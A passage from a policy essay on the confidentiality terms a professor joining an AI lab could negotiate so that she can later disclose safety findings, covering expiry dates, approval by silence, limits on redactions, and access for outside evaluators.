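| Details that help attackers | Needs an exclusion | Needs an exclusion | Needs an exclusion | Keeps them secret | Leaves them out |

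An exception for safety findings would help public debate most. It could let the professor disclose how a model behaved dangerously, which safeguard failed and what the lab did about it, as long as she left out training methods and instructions for repeating an attack. This goes further than the "Right to Warn" letter, which accepted confidentiality as the normal rule. Product managers would resist because customers would read about the failures, and lawyers would object that almost any fact about a model can be called a safety finding. Some safety researchers might also object, because a lab that expected everyone on the safety team to be free to talk later could stop inviting them to the meetings where it plans new models.

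The carve-out therefore needs someone to settle disputes about what it covers. Under its agreement with METR, Anthropic makes that decision itself, which suits Anthropic but would give a former employee little protection. A board committee like OpenAI's would be better, and an outside arbitrator required to decide within two weeks would be better still.

An expiry date suits failed methods and old test results, which lose commercial value quickly. UIDP advises companies and universities to base the confidentiality period on how long the information needs protection. Universities want it as short as possible, partly because they cannot easily monitor a duty that lasts ten years. The start date also matters. Suppose the professor spends two years at the lab and sees her student's method fail three months after she joins. If a two-year confidentiality period starts that day, she can tell him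 about the failure three months after she returns. If it starts on her last day at the lab, he has to wait two years, and he will have wasted one of those years on the method.

Company lawyers would fight hardest over this term, with some reason. In ECT International v. Zwerlein (1999), a Wisconsin appeals court considered a contract that bound an employee to secrecy for one year after he left. The court took the one-year limit as a sign that the company saw no need to protect the information after that, and refused to treat it as a trade secret. A lab could reduce this risk by listing the information the time limit covers and keeping everything else secret. Instructions for making a pathogen should never be on the list, since they are as dangerous after two years as before.

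Approval by silence would help a professor publish a paper she began at the lab. If the lab did not object to a draft within, say, 30 days, it would lose the right to do so. Universities already hold research sponsors to similar limits. A busy reviewer might refuse every draft just before the deadline, so the contract should require a written reason for each refusal. Silence should never count as approval of details that help attackers, because a missed email could then lead to serious harm. The term also would not help in a seminar, where a professor has to answer questions immediately.

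Limiting redactions to named grounds would help when a lab answers promptly but objects to too much. This approach has the best precedent, since Anthropic and OpenAI have each accepted a version of it. The grounds might be trade secrets, customer data, legal advice and attack details. The most valuable part is OpenAI's promise to Apollo not to seek the removal of a finding merely because it is unfavourable, and the professor should ask for the same wording. The lab could then remove the prompts that defeat a safeguard from her paper, but could not make her report the failure rate less precisely. Communications staff would probably resist, because they could not use the named grounds to soften a bad result.

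But METR's experience in November shows that most of the evidence can be cut even on grounds that sound reasonable. The professor would also need METR's right to tell readers about the cuts, though it would be less useful to her than to METR. A gap in an evaluator's report reveals little because the report covers many questions, but in a short paper about one safeguard it may reveal the answer.

A written list, made at departure, of what the professor may share is the most modest of the five terms and the best for teaching. It would broaden the written release that would protect her under trade-secret law. In her last month, she and her manager would add published incidents and general lessons to the methods in that release. The list would cover much of the know-how that the other terms miss, because professors don't submit the advice they give in their offices for approval. She would want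 the contract to say that the list is not complete, or the lab could later treat everything missing from it as forbidden.

Managers would resist, since preparing the list takes time and the lab gains little from it. Lawyers might worry about what a list of permitted subjects implies about the rest. UIDP describes the reverse approach, in which information is confidential only if the company marks it or, when it was shared in conversation, confirms it in writing. That works when two organisations exchange a few documents, but a lab could hardly mark everything an employee reads and hears in two years, so a list of permitted subjects is more practical. As with the trade-secret release, the professor should get the lab to promise the list when it hires her.

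### Getting a lab to agree

Few professors could win all of this alone. A lab that badly wants someone may change her contract, but it has little reason to change everyone's. Universities are in a better position because they grant the leave, and they could make it conditional on a contract that limits redaction and protects teaching. A university that did this alone might lose the professor to the lab permanently, so it would help if several adopted the same terms. UIDP's guidance is a possible starting point, but it covers deals between universities and companies and leaves out even the confidentiality terms in professors' consulting contracts.

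Labs could, at almost no commercial cost, let former employees talk freely to the evaluators who already work inside. METR's team at Anthropic has access to much of the same confidential material and has promised to protect it. If the professor had worked there, she could then tell the team about an incident or a weak test, and they could check her memory against the records and publish what Anthropic's terms allow. Under an ordinary NDA, she would need the company's permission even for that conversation. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic aims to publish a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support such evaluators, covering their funding, access and independence. A right to hear from former staff would fit under access.
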